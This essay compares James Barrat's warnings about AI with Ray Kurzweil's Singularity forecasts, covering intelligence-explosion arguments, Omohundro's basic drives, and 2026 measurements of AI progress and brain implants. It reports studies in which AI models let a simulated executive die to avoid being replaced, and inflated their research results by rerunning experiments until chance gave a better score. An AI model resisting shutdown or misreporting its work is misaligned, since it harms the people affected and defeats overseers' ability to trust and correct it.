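# James Barrat's critique of Ray Kurzweil and Singularity optimism

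## What did Kurzweil promise, and why did Barrat come to doubt it?

Ray Kurzweil and James Barrat both expect people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person across a wide range of mental tasks. They also expect superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person at nearly all mental tasks, to follow soon after. Kurzweil, an inventor, has argued for decades that such machines will help free people from disease, old age and the limits of their own brains. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, answered in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that these machines will probably end the human era unless people prepare for them very carefully.

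Kurzweil began forecasting technology as an inventor. In the 1970s he noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the engineers get them to work. He began to model how memory, processors and communications improve, so that he could design a product for the parts that would exist when it went on sale. His inventions include systems for text and speech recognition and for musical synthesis, and by 2024 he was a principal researcher at Google. He also extended his models beyond product design and wrote books about the future of humanity.

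Barrat had no such background. According to the podcaster Nikola Danaylov's *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), he had spent twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and public television, on subjects from the Gospel of Judas to cave diving in the Bahamas. Danaylov also called Barrat's book the most thorough reply to Kurzweil that he had read.

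### The forecast

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that supercomputers would have the raw power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test of machine intelligence in 1950. A machine passes if people conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a human.

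Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and kept it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He takes passing the Turing test to mean that a machine has mastered language and common sense. Turing never specified how to run the test, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, wrote stricter rules. Kurzweil adds that a program that solved any mathematics problem instantly would obviously be a machine, so to pass, a program will have to seem much duller than it is. On his account, "human-level" in 2029 therefore means something already well ahead of the best people in most fields.

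His other date is 2045, when he expects the Singularity. He predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Soon afterward, he expects, the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over. He bases both dates on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that evolution and technology advance exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

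In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguished from living forever. Nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, would reverse ageing from inside the body, and some would do the work of red blood cells. Others would enter the capillaries of the brain and add to its intelligence. By 2100 the nonbiological share of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided mind. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that nanobots would also overcome pollution and poverty. He reassured those who preferred to stay as they were that the superhuman intelligences would appear to them to be "our devoted servants".

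In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that biotechnology will cure diseases and lengthen healthy life within about a decade, that medicine will then defeat ageing, and that the enlargement of the brain will come last. He also acknowledges that humanity may not survive if people handle the change badly.

### Several meanings of one word

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity outgrows every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly applied it to history, saying that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Later writers gave the word different meanings, and Barrat complained, in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, that people now switch freely between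 them.

Barrat counts three well-developed definitions of the singularity. He puts I. J. Good's first, in a chapter that the website io9 republished as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good was a British statistician who broke codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. He never used the word "singularity", but in a 1965 paper he described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to design better machines sets off rapid self-improvement.

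Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, after which the old rules stop applying. His 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* lists four routes: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do so together with its users, the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Good's self-improving machine fits the first route, and the other three don't require it.

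Kurzweil uses the term "Singularity" in the broadest sense. In 2005 he defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* separates this usage, a disruption of every part of life at once, from looser talk of fast-improving technologies disrupting one industry after another. By 2024 Kurzweil had tied the word more closely to his expectation that people will merge their minds with AI through implants, links to outside computers and, eventually, uploading. He also stressed that the term is a metaphor, since growth rates stay finite but present-day minds cannot imagine the result.

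The argument depends heavily on how the Singularity is defined. Kurzweil accepts Good's loop of self-improvement and lists it among the principles of his Singularity. But Good wrote that the explosion would leave human intelligence "far behind", whereas Kurzweil expects people to advance along with the machines. Barrat fears Good's version. Even if all of Kurzweil's curves are correct, they don't show which of the two to expect.

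Barrat also noticed that people who quote Good tend to leave out a condition. Good famously wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* quotes Good's paragraph at the head of a section but ends it with a full stop just before the condition.

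### How Barrat changed his mind

In 2000 Barrat was making a film for the cable channel TLC about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew. He interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. In recollections published by Science Book a Day in 2013, Barrat described Kurzweil and Brooks as "casually optimistic". Kurzweil told him there would be no alien invasion of robots coming over the hill, "because they'll be made by us". Brooks insisted that intelligent robots would be allies.

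Clarke disagreed with both. He thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind" and added, "Intelligence will win out." Barrat recalled in Smithsonian magazine's interview *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that Clarke expected people to lose a contest for survival but was vague about what form it would take.

Barrat now most often connects Clarke with a slightly different remark, that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, not the fastest or strongest, and that once they share the planet with something more intelligent, that thing will steer instead. He credited this to Clarke in WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), but when he was promoting the book he had given almost the same words to both Smithsonian magazine and Science Book a Day as his own. Perhaps he was paraphrasing Clarke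 all along. The idea is consistent with "Intelligence will win out", but the polished wording may owe as much to Barrat as to Clarke.

His accounts of the conversion differ a little too. He told Smithsonian magazine that Clarke's pessimism went against everything he had thought about AI, and that it led him to start interviewing experts. Danaylov likewise credits the Clarke interview with transforming Barrat's views entirely. Yet in 2026 Barrat told WXXI that when he started the book, around 2009 or 2010, he meant it as "kind of a celebration". He admired Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he still calls profound, and he thought of the internet as a giant brain that was developing its own intelligence. He would hardly have planned that book if Clarke had fully converted him in 2000. Clarke probably left him with a doubt, which he says he "kept coming back to", and his research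 later changed his mind.

In his research, Barrat found that AI experts would lecture for most of an hour on what the technology could do, then mention in the last few minutes that it might also escape control or destroy everyone. He decided that the danger they mentioned last was the real story. Barrat now calls this habit "the five minute problem". The title of the book's second chapter, "The Two-Minute Problem", apparently refers to the same habit.

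Barrat found an unexpected ally in Good, who had died in 2009. He had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil, since the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. While visiting Good's friends in Blacksburg, Virginia, Barrat obtained a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 to accompany an award and had never read aloud. Writing about himself in the third person, Good said he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good gave no technical argument in the note, and one man's change of mind does little to settle the question, but it mattered to Barrat because the person who had originated the idea now shared his view of it.

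### *Our Final Invention*

Barrat opens the finished book with an account of how an AGI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Later in the chapter he states his thesis, that AI could drive humanity to extinction and that this outcome is "not just possible, but likely" unless careful preparation begins now. His argument does not depend on machines hating people, an assumption he calls an anthropomorphic fallacy. But he thinks it is just as irrational to assume that a machine a thousand times more intelligent than its makers would love and protect them, so he rejects Kurzweil's picture of machines as devoted servants. He compares humans to field mice, whose nests farmers plough up without bearing them any ill will.

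Barrat claims little of this as his own. He credits Good, Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro's "basic drives" are aims, such as self-protection and gaining resources, that would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that his new contribution concerned the years before AGI, when he expected governments and criminals to misuse weaker systems. He wanted a science for understanding AGI before anyone built it. He also wanted AI developers to hold a meeting modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for splicing DNA.

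Barrat worked as a filmmaker would, travelling to interview researchers, including Kurzweil, and setting their answers beside his own commentary. The risk analyst Seth Baum, reviewing the book in Scientific American, praised the clear journalistic prose this produced. The method suits a survey of what informed people believe but is weaker for finding out which of them is right, which matters whenever Barrat relies on an expert's worry.

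Two of the sixteen chapters in Barrat's book have titles that refer to Kurzweil: Chapter 9, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", and Chapter 10, "The Singularitarian". A Singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and shapes their life or work around it, though some writers keep the word for those who want to bring the Singularity about safely. Kurzweil calls himself one in his 2005 book, in a chapter headed "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Barrat calls him a "Singularity pitchman" in his own book and the "chief apologist for advanced technologies" in the Smithsonian interview.

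The hardback came out in October 2013 and a paperback in 2015. A 2023 reissue added what Barrat's publisher billed as "an urgent new preface". In it, Barrat was glad that many researchers had since joined in the warning, but ended by saying he was frightened. Barrat's second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025. It takes its title from Good's phrase and deals with generative AI, which produces text and images and hardly existed when Barrat began.

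Barrat has three objections to Kurzweil. He argues that accelerating progress is no reason to be calm about where it leads, that merging people with machines would not make superintelligence safe, and that Singularity enthusiasts, Kurzweil foremost among them, played down the danger.

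## Does accelerating progress give any reason for calm?

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on the claim that technological progress accelerates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people expect the future to arrive at the pace they are used to because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Over longer stretches, he wrote, technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. For example, engineers design new computers on the ones they already have. As computers become more useful for the money, people also spend more on them, which raises the growth rate itself.

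He put this into a small model. Call the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers W. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge builds up at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself. With the constants rolled into one number, k:

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds the world's spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = kNW. The growth rate is now kN, which rises as long as spending does. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. His equations do produce it, although the formula he prints for it contains an error and gives slower growth. He checked the idea against 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950,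 every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

No single technology sustains this growth, and Kurzweil doesn't claim that one does. Each follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and levelling off as the method reaches its limits. Growth continues because another method takes over. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

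### Twenty thousand years in a century

In the essay, Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote it. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Calculating a total from this requires choosing one rate for each decade, even though the rate doubles during the decade.

Kurzweil's figure fits the rate at the decade's close. The first decade ends at twice the starting rate, so its ten years count as 20. The second counts as 40, and the tenth, which ends at 1,024 times the starting rate, counts as 10,240:

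10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same rule explains his claim that people will see a century of progress in 25 years, since 20 + 40 + half of 80 makes 100. It also fits the writer Stewart Brand's account of one of Kurzweil's talks. In *Escape velocity*, Brand reports that Kurzweil promised 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100.

Other ways of counting give smaller totals:

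| Rate used for each decade | Progress in 100 years | Time until the first century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | about 34 years |
| Rate rising smoothly | about 14,760 years | about 30 years |
| Closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years |

The most natural reading of "doubling every decade" is a smoothly rising rate, and on that reading Kurzweil's headline number is more than a third too high even if all his assumptions hold. The number is also vague, because nobody has a unit for measuring a year of progress. Kurzweil judges the rate by how quickly major innovations have followed one another, which depends on which innovations he counts.

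But the shape of the curve matters more here than the total, and it is the same under all three rules. About half of the century's change arrives in the last ten years, and only 3 percent in the first fifty. People who waited until the halfway point to see whether the technology was causing trouble would have seen almost none of the century's change.

Accelerating progress is bad news for anyone who needs time to prepare. It need not make things worse if safety work speeds up as much as AI development does, and some of that work might, since researchers can use AI too. But laws, treaties and inspections mostly take as long as they always have, and as progress accelerates, more changes in that time.

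### The same curve, the opposite lesson

Kurzweil knew that accelerating progress would bring dangers sooner as well as benefits. In the essay he recalls a Nobel laureate who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanomachines because nobody would build them for a hundred years. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that because progress was accelerating, it would take only about 25. He was defending Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for giving up certain dangerous technologies. Kurzweil rejected that remedy but thought Joy was right about what was feasible. He also wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", at least for people who have not enhanced their minds.

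Kurzweil's calm comes from a separate belief, that people will merge with the machines and that whatever intelligence emerges will still represent human civilization. The curve can't support that belief. Its model has variables for what computers can do (V), what engineers know (W) and what people spend (N). It has no variable for a machine's aims, so a machine with terrible aims would fall on the same line of his graph as a kind one.

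Barrat accepts Kurzweil's view that progress is accelerating. In a 2017 interview with the geology blog Mountain Beltway, *A conversation with James Barrat*, he said that he, like Kurzweil, expected AGI by about 2030, and that it might come as early as 2025. He also said that AI was approaching faster than any other risk, including climate change. He was still using Kurzweil's argument in May 2026, when he told WXXI that Kurzweil had once pointed out to him that human brains are "flatlining" while AI improves exponentially. To Barrat, this meant that machines would soon be more intelligent than people and would take control.

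### Why Barrat expects harm

Accelerating progress doesn't establish Barrat's conclusion either. He also needs reasons to think that people would lose control of a superintelligence and that it would then hurt them. He takes the first reason mainly from Good and the second from Omohundro.

Good derives his intelligence explosion from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than its makers could. Barrat calls this a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous, because the runaway happens only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough. If the difficulty of the next design grows faster than the designer's ability, the machines still improve, but more and more slowly. Good seems to have thought the steps were small.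 He guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the budget might get them an ultraintelligent one.

Good's own forecast shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion gives little indication of when it would happen. Adam Becker reports in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, that in 1962 Good expected the explosion by 1978.

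Good's often omitted condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, is more useful to Barrat, who reads it as an admission that people would not know how to control the machine themselves. The builders would need a docile machine before they could get its advice on keeping it docile, so they would have to solve at least the problem of making it docile without its help.

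In 1998, Good changed "survival" to "extinction" because of international competition, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Acceleration makes this worry more serious. If machines improve slowly, a country that pauses for six months to check its work loses little. If they double in ability every few months, both the country and its rivals know that a six-month pause could put it hopelessly behind.

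Omohundro gives a reason to expect damage. A machine that chooses whatever action best advances its goal will usually make more progress if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to collect money, energy and computing power, because they would help with nearly any goal. And it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a machine with a different goal would no longer pursue the present one. Omohundro calls these basic drives, and even a machine built to play chess could have them.

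In May 2026 Barrat told WXXI that Omohundro had "proved mathematically with rational agent economic theory" that AI will covet resources and resist being turned off. This overstates the 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro does draw on a theorem from economics, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some measure of value, but his argument from that theorem to the drives is informal. He describes the drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Whether a given machine resists shutdown depends on what it values, what it knows and what options it has. The argument gives a good reason to expect trouble by default, but it doesn't prove that every AI will cause it.

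Barrat also overstates the experiments. He told WXXI that an AI had, "in a toy way", arranged for its maker to be gassed in a room without oxygen because he was planning to unplug it. The details match *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers had language models handle email at a fictional company. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who intended to replace the model was already trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Many of the models cancelled it in some runs.

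So no model lured anyone into the room, the victim was an invented executive, and the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few good choices. The result is still disturbing, because models would sometimes let a person die in the simulation when that person stood in the way of their continued operation or their assigned goal. This is the kind of behaviour we would expect if Omohundro's argument is right, though a language model might also behave this way because it was trained on many stories in which machines do.

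### Where the curve might stop

Many critics have told Kurzweil that exponential growth always ends. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, tries to show this by following Kurzweil's numbers until they become ridiculous. He starts from the claim that the world will fit twenty years of progress into fourteen years and then into seven, and keeps halving the time. After fifteen steps, about 27 years later, all the technological change of the twentieth century would happen in about eight hours.

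This curve is steeper than the one in Kurzweil's essay. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on never adds up to more than 28, so Bess's version would reach infinite progress within 28 years. If the rate merely doubles each decade, the same twenty years of progress would still take between two and three years by then, which is startlingly fast but not absurd.

Bess's other example, a nuclear chain reaction, is stronger. The number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly until the fuel runs out or the blast scatters it. He is right that the doubling has to stop, but it stops too late to prevent the explosion. For Barrat's argument to hold, growth has to last only until machines can outmatch people, so it doesn't matter if growth stops after that.

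Becker has a more damaging objection. He cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. In Kurzweil's equation, dW/dt = kNW, eighteen times the resources should have made the growth rate eighteen times as high. Kurzweil's N is spending on computers rather than research effort, but the same objection applies. If the growth rate stayed level while effort rose, k must have been falling, because each new idea was harder to find than the one before.

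Becker also thinks that Kurzweil's list of historical milestones creates the acceleration it is supposed to reveal. People remember the recent past in more detail, so the entries on such a list bunch up towards the present. Kurzweil left out gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease, among many other things. This objection seriously weakens the version of the law that runs from the first cells to the internet. It is less damaging to the narrower claim about computing, for which Kurzweil had data on prices and speeds.

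Kurzweil was partly right about chips. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented the FinFET transistor and sits on Intel's board, told Becker that manufacturers now stack transistors in layers, much as Kurzweil expected. She says this will keep the number of transistors on the most advanced chips growing exponentially through the end of the decade. But the cost per transistor, which Kurzweil cared about most, has recently gone up.

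Kurzweil had already answered the general objection. He wrote that rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but innovation keeps producing better tools for further innovation. He conceded that matter and energy set a limit, but did not expect anyone to approach it this century. Barrat was less careful when he told WXXI that once a machine matches people, its intelligence will double regularly "from now until the end of time". Nothing he cites supports this claim, and his argument does not need it.

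### What researchers measured in 2026

People can measure whether growth in AI has begun to flatten. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried out the update, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly but becoming harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of these abilities are still growing exponentially.

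So the curve has not levelled off yet, at least for work such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The task lengths themselves are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap between METR's chart and everyday use. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time,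 extrapolations of the chart gave lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. He adds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. So the growth is fast, but extrapolating from test results probably greatly overstates what the models can do in everyday work.

Whether AI is speeding up the making of AI matters even more to the dispute between Kurzweil and Barrat. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would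 prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this for themselves.

This is Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which tools help build better tools. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound. In the chip industry, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offset an eighteenfold increase in effort, and the same could happen here.

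Good's explosion also requires machines that can do the inventing, and in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that they could not yet do it well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the group gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to devise a new way of training AI, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, still failed to match it. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

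Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the results, but Owen and Bye can't say whether it was deliberate cheating or confusion. The behavior illustrates Barrat's more basic point that a machine can grow more capable without becoming more inclined to do what people want, though it has nothing to do with seizing resources.

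### Barrat's record as a forecaster

Barrat's dates for AGI have been a little early. According to WXXI, he warned in 2014 that AI could surpass human intelligence within a decade, and in 2017 he thought 2025 was possible. In May 2026 he acknowledged that nobody had yet created AGI. His main estimate of about 2030 could still prove right, and it has held up better than the average answer of 2045 from the AI developers he polled before 2017. He also told Mountain Beltway that AGI would probably come from machines that program better than people, which looks like a good guess now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. None of this tests his forecast of extinction, which can't be confirmed before it happens.

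Barrat says he was "really wrong" about who would build AGI first. He had expected it to be the National Security Agency, which had a secret budget that he put at $50 billion, or another part of government. Private companies took the lead instead, including some that didn't exist when he was writing. He had partly corrected himself by 2017, when he told Mountain Beltway that the best programmers had gone to firms such as Google and Amazon, though the military still had "deep pockets". The mistake does little to weaken his case, because companies chasing the same market also have reasons to hurry, much as Good feared that competition between nations would keep anyone from stopping. Barrat said in the 2017 interview that the trillions of dollars at stake almost guaranteed that companies would develop AI "with haste, not stewardship".

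## Would merging with machines make superintelligence safe?

Kurzweil thinks the merger has already started. He told Fortune (2013) that search engines and similar tools are "brain extenders" and "part of who we are". People lost the skill of long division because of pocket calculators, he said, but the calculators never went away and neither will Google. In *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, Thompson (2017) reports that he expects such devices to move inside the body and brain, though he called the difference between inside and outside "an arbitrary distinction".

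Implants are the next stage. Surgeons already place electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants help deaf people hear. Kurzweil told Las Vegas Weekly in 2013 that devices like these would become much more common, and that computers would eventually reach the brain through the bloodstream, without surgery. He had described these computers in his 2005 book, where he called them nanobots.

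Kurzweil expects the link to the cloud in the 2030s to be wireless, with computers at the other end simulating extra layers of neurons. He told Science Friday in 2024 (*'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*) that thinking would feel the same as it does now, except that what people look up on their phones would appear in their minds. In *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he says that our ancestors became human when they last gained more neocortex, two million years ago. He predicts a similar leap in abstract thought.

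The last stage is uploading, in which a person's mind would run entirely on a computer. Kurzweil points out that an ordinary brain replaces nearly all its material within a few months, and he argued in 2005 that the pattern matters more than the material. Philosophers can dispute whether an upload would be the same person or only a copy, but the answer hardly matters for safety, because a faithful copy would have the same values.

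### An extension, not a rival

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the link to the cloud will make AI "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. He made the safety argument more directly in 2005, when he wrote that AI would be embedded in human bodies and brains and that "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

Kurzweil conceded in the same passage that there is no absolute protection against strong AI. In 2017 he told Thompson that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable" and that no subroutine would keep an AI benign. Rather than relying on control, he wanted people to practise now the values they want the future to have, expecting the machines to inherit those values because they will emerge from human society. He admitted that this strategy was not foolproof.

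Merging with machines would make superintelligence safe only if four things are true. People must be able to build the link, and they must do so before any independent AI is beyond their control. The human part of the combined mind must keep its influence over the rest. And human values must be safe enough in a mind with that much power.

### Barrat's "aggression multiplier"

In the Smithsonian magazine interview, Barrat accurately summarized Kurzweil's view that a partly human superintelligence would in theory be safe. He replied that "we humans aren't reliably safe", so superintelligent humans probably wouldn't be either. He said nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence rises. He added that people have a biological basis for aggression, which machines lack, and that superintelligence "could very well be an aggression multiplier".

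Barrat's objection concerns whether human values are safe when amplified. In the interview, he did not dispute that people could build the link, that it would come in time, or that the human part would stay in charge. His objection is a strong one because engineering success would not answer it. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he suggested that a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than one descended from creatures that fought to survive.

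Kurzweil has since granted some of this, telling Science Friday that somebody "not of right mind who has a lot of intelligence" could be a problem. A few such people might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would use superhuman intelligence to kill on a vast scale, a billion merged people would include a thousand of them.

How much damage they could do depends on how evenly the power spreads. If everyone gains it together, the other 999,999,000 can restrain them, much as police and neighbours do now. Kurzweil expects it to spread widely. When people object that only the wealthy will have these tools, he replies that people said the same about smartphones, which billions now own. But smartphones took years to reach that many people, and little harm came from some people getting them a few years early. By Kurzweil's figures, the first people to merge with machines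 would have thousands of times the mental capacity of everyone still waiting.

Barrat's point about ethics is weaker than it sounds, because if we don't know what greater intelligence does to people, it might make them kinder. This uncertainty undermines any promise that merging with machines would be safe, but it doesn't show that merging would be dangerous.

### Can a machine without aggression still be dangerous?

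In the same interview, Barrat said that self-improving machines would develop drives "much like our own" and would "beg, borrow, steal and worse" to get what they need. This seems to contradict his claim that machines lack our aggression.

The two claims are compatible. Barrat uses "aggression" to mean something people inherit from evolution, whereas Omohundro's basic drives come from having a goal. A machine built to win at chess might seize computers that a hospital needs, without any hostility towards the patients. Barrat blurs this distinction in a passage from his book quoted on Goodreads, where he writes that the prospect of destruction would make a chess-playing robot "downright angry".

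The writer S. Abbas Raza disputes that machines would have such drives. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he argued that only a fully Darwinian process of evolution could give a creature autonomous purposes like those people have. If he is right, Kurzweil's merger would be the dangerous choice, because it would bring human purposes to a machine that had none of its own. But Omohundro's argument applies even if a machine's goals come from someone else.

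A more serious tension arises from Barrat's warning to Smithsonian magazine that machines will be "super-intelligent psychopaths" if nobody can build ethics into them. He said that programming ethics is extremely hard because moral norms vary between cultures, change over time and depend on context. But a person who merged with a machine would already have a conscience, having learned what counts as harm over years among other people, without anyone writing out the rules. The merger would therefore supply much of what Barrat says nobody knows how to program. In his reply, he considers the aggression that people inherit but not the affection and guilt.

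A mind that began as human would therefore probably be safer than one built from scratch, at least at the start. It is harder to say whether it would stay safer. People behave well partly because they need one another and can't easily escape the consequences of behaving badly. Someone millions of times more capable than their neighbours would have neither reason to behave well.

### Would the merger come in time?

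Kurzweil's dates create a further problem for his argument. He expects human-level AI by 2029 but the link to the cloud only in the 2030s, and he writes that people will engineer the link "aided by superhuman AI". So superhuman AI would exist before the link he expects to make it safe, and would help design that link. This objection comes from comparing Kurzweil's own predictions; Barrat did not raise it in his reply to Smithsonian magazine.

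The cover of Kurzweil's 2024 book suggests a longer gap, with superintelligent AI arriving during the 2030s and a direct connection to the brain by 2045. Whether the gap lasts one year or fifteen, something other than the merger has to keep AI under control until then. If people have found a way to do that, they may not need the merger for safety. Otherwise, they will be asking an AI they can't control to design the connection to their brains.

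Barrat's book offers some support for this objection. According to a passage from it quoted on Goodreads, within five years of a machine matching one person's intellectual ability, its successor will be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. If the first machine arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, its successor would arrive by 2034, quite possibly before the link exists.

The safety argument requires a person and an AI to share one mind, and nobody has done that yet. Kurzweil could answer that there is no gap, because people began merging with machines when they started carrying phones. But this uses "merger" in a different sense, since a phone gives its owner answers from an AI without any control over the AI's goals.

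Kurzweil's hardware figures also favour independent machines over merging with them. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and in 2023 $1,000 bought hardware that could perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. By his estimate, the raw computing power for a separate artificial mind is already cheap, while connecting a brain to a computer still usually requires opening the skull.

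### Brain implants in 2026

In January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. An accident had left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, and he was the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant picks up the movements he intends to make, and software turns them into movements of a cursor. This is more modest than the future Vance describes in *The Merge*, which presents Arbaugh as the forerunner of a time when human and artificial intelligence become one.

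By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that US regulators had also approved the company's first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. The company has invited people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. The implant does not cure the disease or restore natural speech.

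Several Chinese teams together have more patients. The technology site 科技区角 reported in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) that about 120 people in China had carried an implant for over a month and still had it. China was the first country to approve a brain implant for commercial use, according to Scientific American. The device, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp things. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November.

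These devices can change the lives of the people who have them. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which one paralysed person typed 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6 percent of them. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested a speech implant in the home of Casey Harrell, a man with ALS. But all of these devices replace an ability lost to illness or injury, and none adds to a healthy person's intelligence.

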